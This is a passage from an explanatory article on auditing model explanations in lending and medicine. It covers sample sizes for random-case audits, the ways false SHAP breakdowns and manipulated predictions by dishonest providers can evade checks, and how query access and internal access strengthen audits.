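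Local explanations of transparent models often cover larger regions. A tree's path is a local explanation whose region is the leaf. If the smallest leaf holds 1 percent of people, 1,000 cases will include about ten from that leaf, enough to expose a badly wrong path. The lower bound also assumes that at least one input varies continuously. The invented scorecard has only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of bands, so many applicants share the same combination. But a scorecard with 15 items and five bands for each would have about 30 billion combinations.

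A SHAP breakdown specifies neither a region nor a rule, so SHAP falls outside the paper's definition and the bounds don't show how hard it is to audit. An auditor can check that the contributions add up and, for a model that the lender describes as additive, that people with the same value get the same contribution. False breakdowns can pass both checks. For example, if each value of one input always occurs with the same value of another, the lender can shift contributions from one to the other in every breakdown without creating a contradiction.

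An honest explanation can also pass the paper's test and still mislead people. For example, the lender's statement about income and age has a local loss of zero but would mislead the young applicant. The paper treats a low explainability loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and calls for an independent auditor with more access to the model.

### What more access adds

An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs avoids many of these obstacles. The auditor can enter a value from the segment that 1,000 random cases missed, or change only one of two inputs that always occur together. If the invented scorecard returned its total, 13 runs would be enough to predict the total for all 125 combinations. One run would serve as a reference, and four more for each of the three items would show how many points every other band adds or removes, including rare bands that a passive auditor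 might wait a long time to see.

The 13 runs are enough only because the scorecard is additive. The method in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) doesn't assume additivity. It searches for a small group of inputs that largely determines a model's decisions. A group's relevance is the chance that the model gives the same decision to two random people who match on every input in the group. The method chooses pairs of cases that share some inputs and differ on others, and with high probability it finds a group whose relevance is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. Finding such groups from random cases alone is known to be hard.

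The bound on running time rises steeply with the size of the group. It grows with (ck/ε)^k, where k is the maximum group size, c is the largest number of values any input can take, and ε is the margin. For groups of three inputs with five values each and a margin of 0.1, that factor is about 3.4 million. The method also assumes that inputs vary independently, but some, such as income and employment, do not. It returns a list of inputs without showing how the model uses them.

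Access to a model's internal calculations can help further. In one experiment, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested detectors meant to identify whether a neural network's prediction came from the input its provider claimed. Detectors given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they used. Detection improved with access to more of the network's hidden layers. The manipulation was designed to produce plausible predictions, so the prediction-only detectors were bound to perform poorly, but a dishonest provider would design it the same way.

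An auditor with a complete additive model can read every segment of every curve, including segments with no cases. This is how Caruana's team found the unsupported stretch of the pneumonia model's heart rate curve. The auditor can also look up the size of each interaction and confirm that the model omits an input, instead of inferring this from a run of zeros in the explained cases. If the model has thousands of terms, the auditor has the same information but may still need software, or a sample of cases, to find the parts that matter.

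Single cases remain useful even when a lender discloses its model, because the model doesn't show how people use it. Recalculating real decisions tests whether the lender is using that model. If its actual model gives different results for 1 percent of applicants, a random sample of 300 cases will include at least one mismatch about 95 percent of the time. Cases also show how many people fall in each segment and whether staff overrule the model. They can reveal faults in the data too. In the hospital study, charts of pooled contributions exposed a broken records link. Only the person concerned can spot some of these faults. The New Zealand heart-risk equation is public, but an auditor who checked every coefficient wouldn't learn that the 66-year-old woman doesn't have diabetes, whereas she could find the error by reading her own breakdown.
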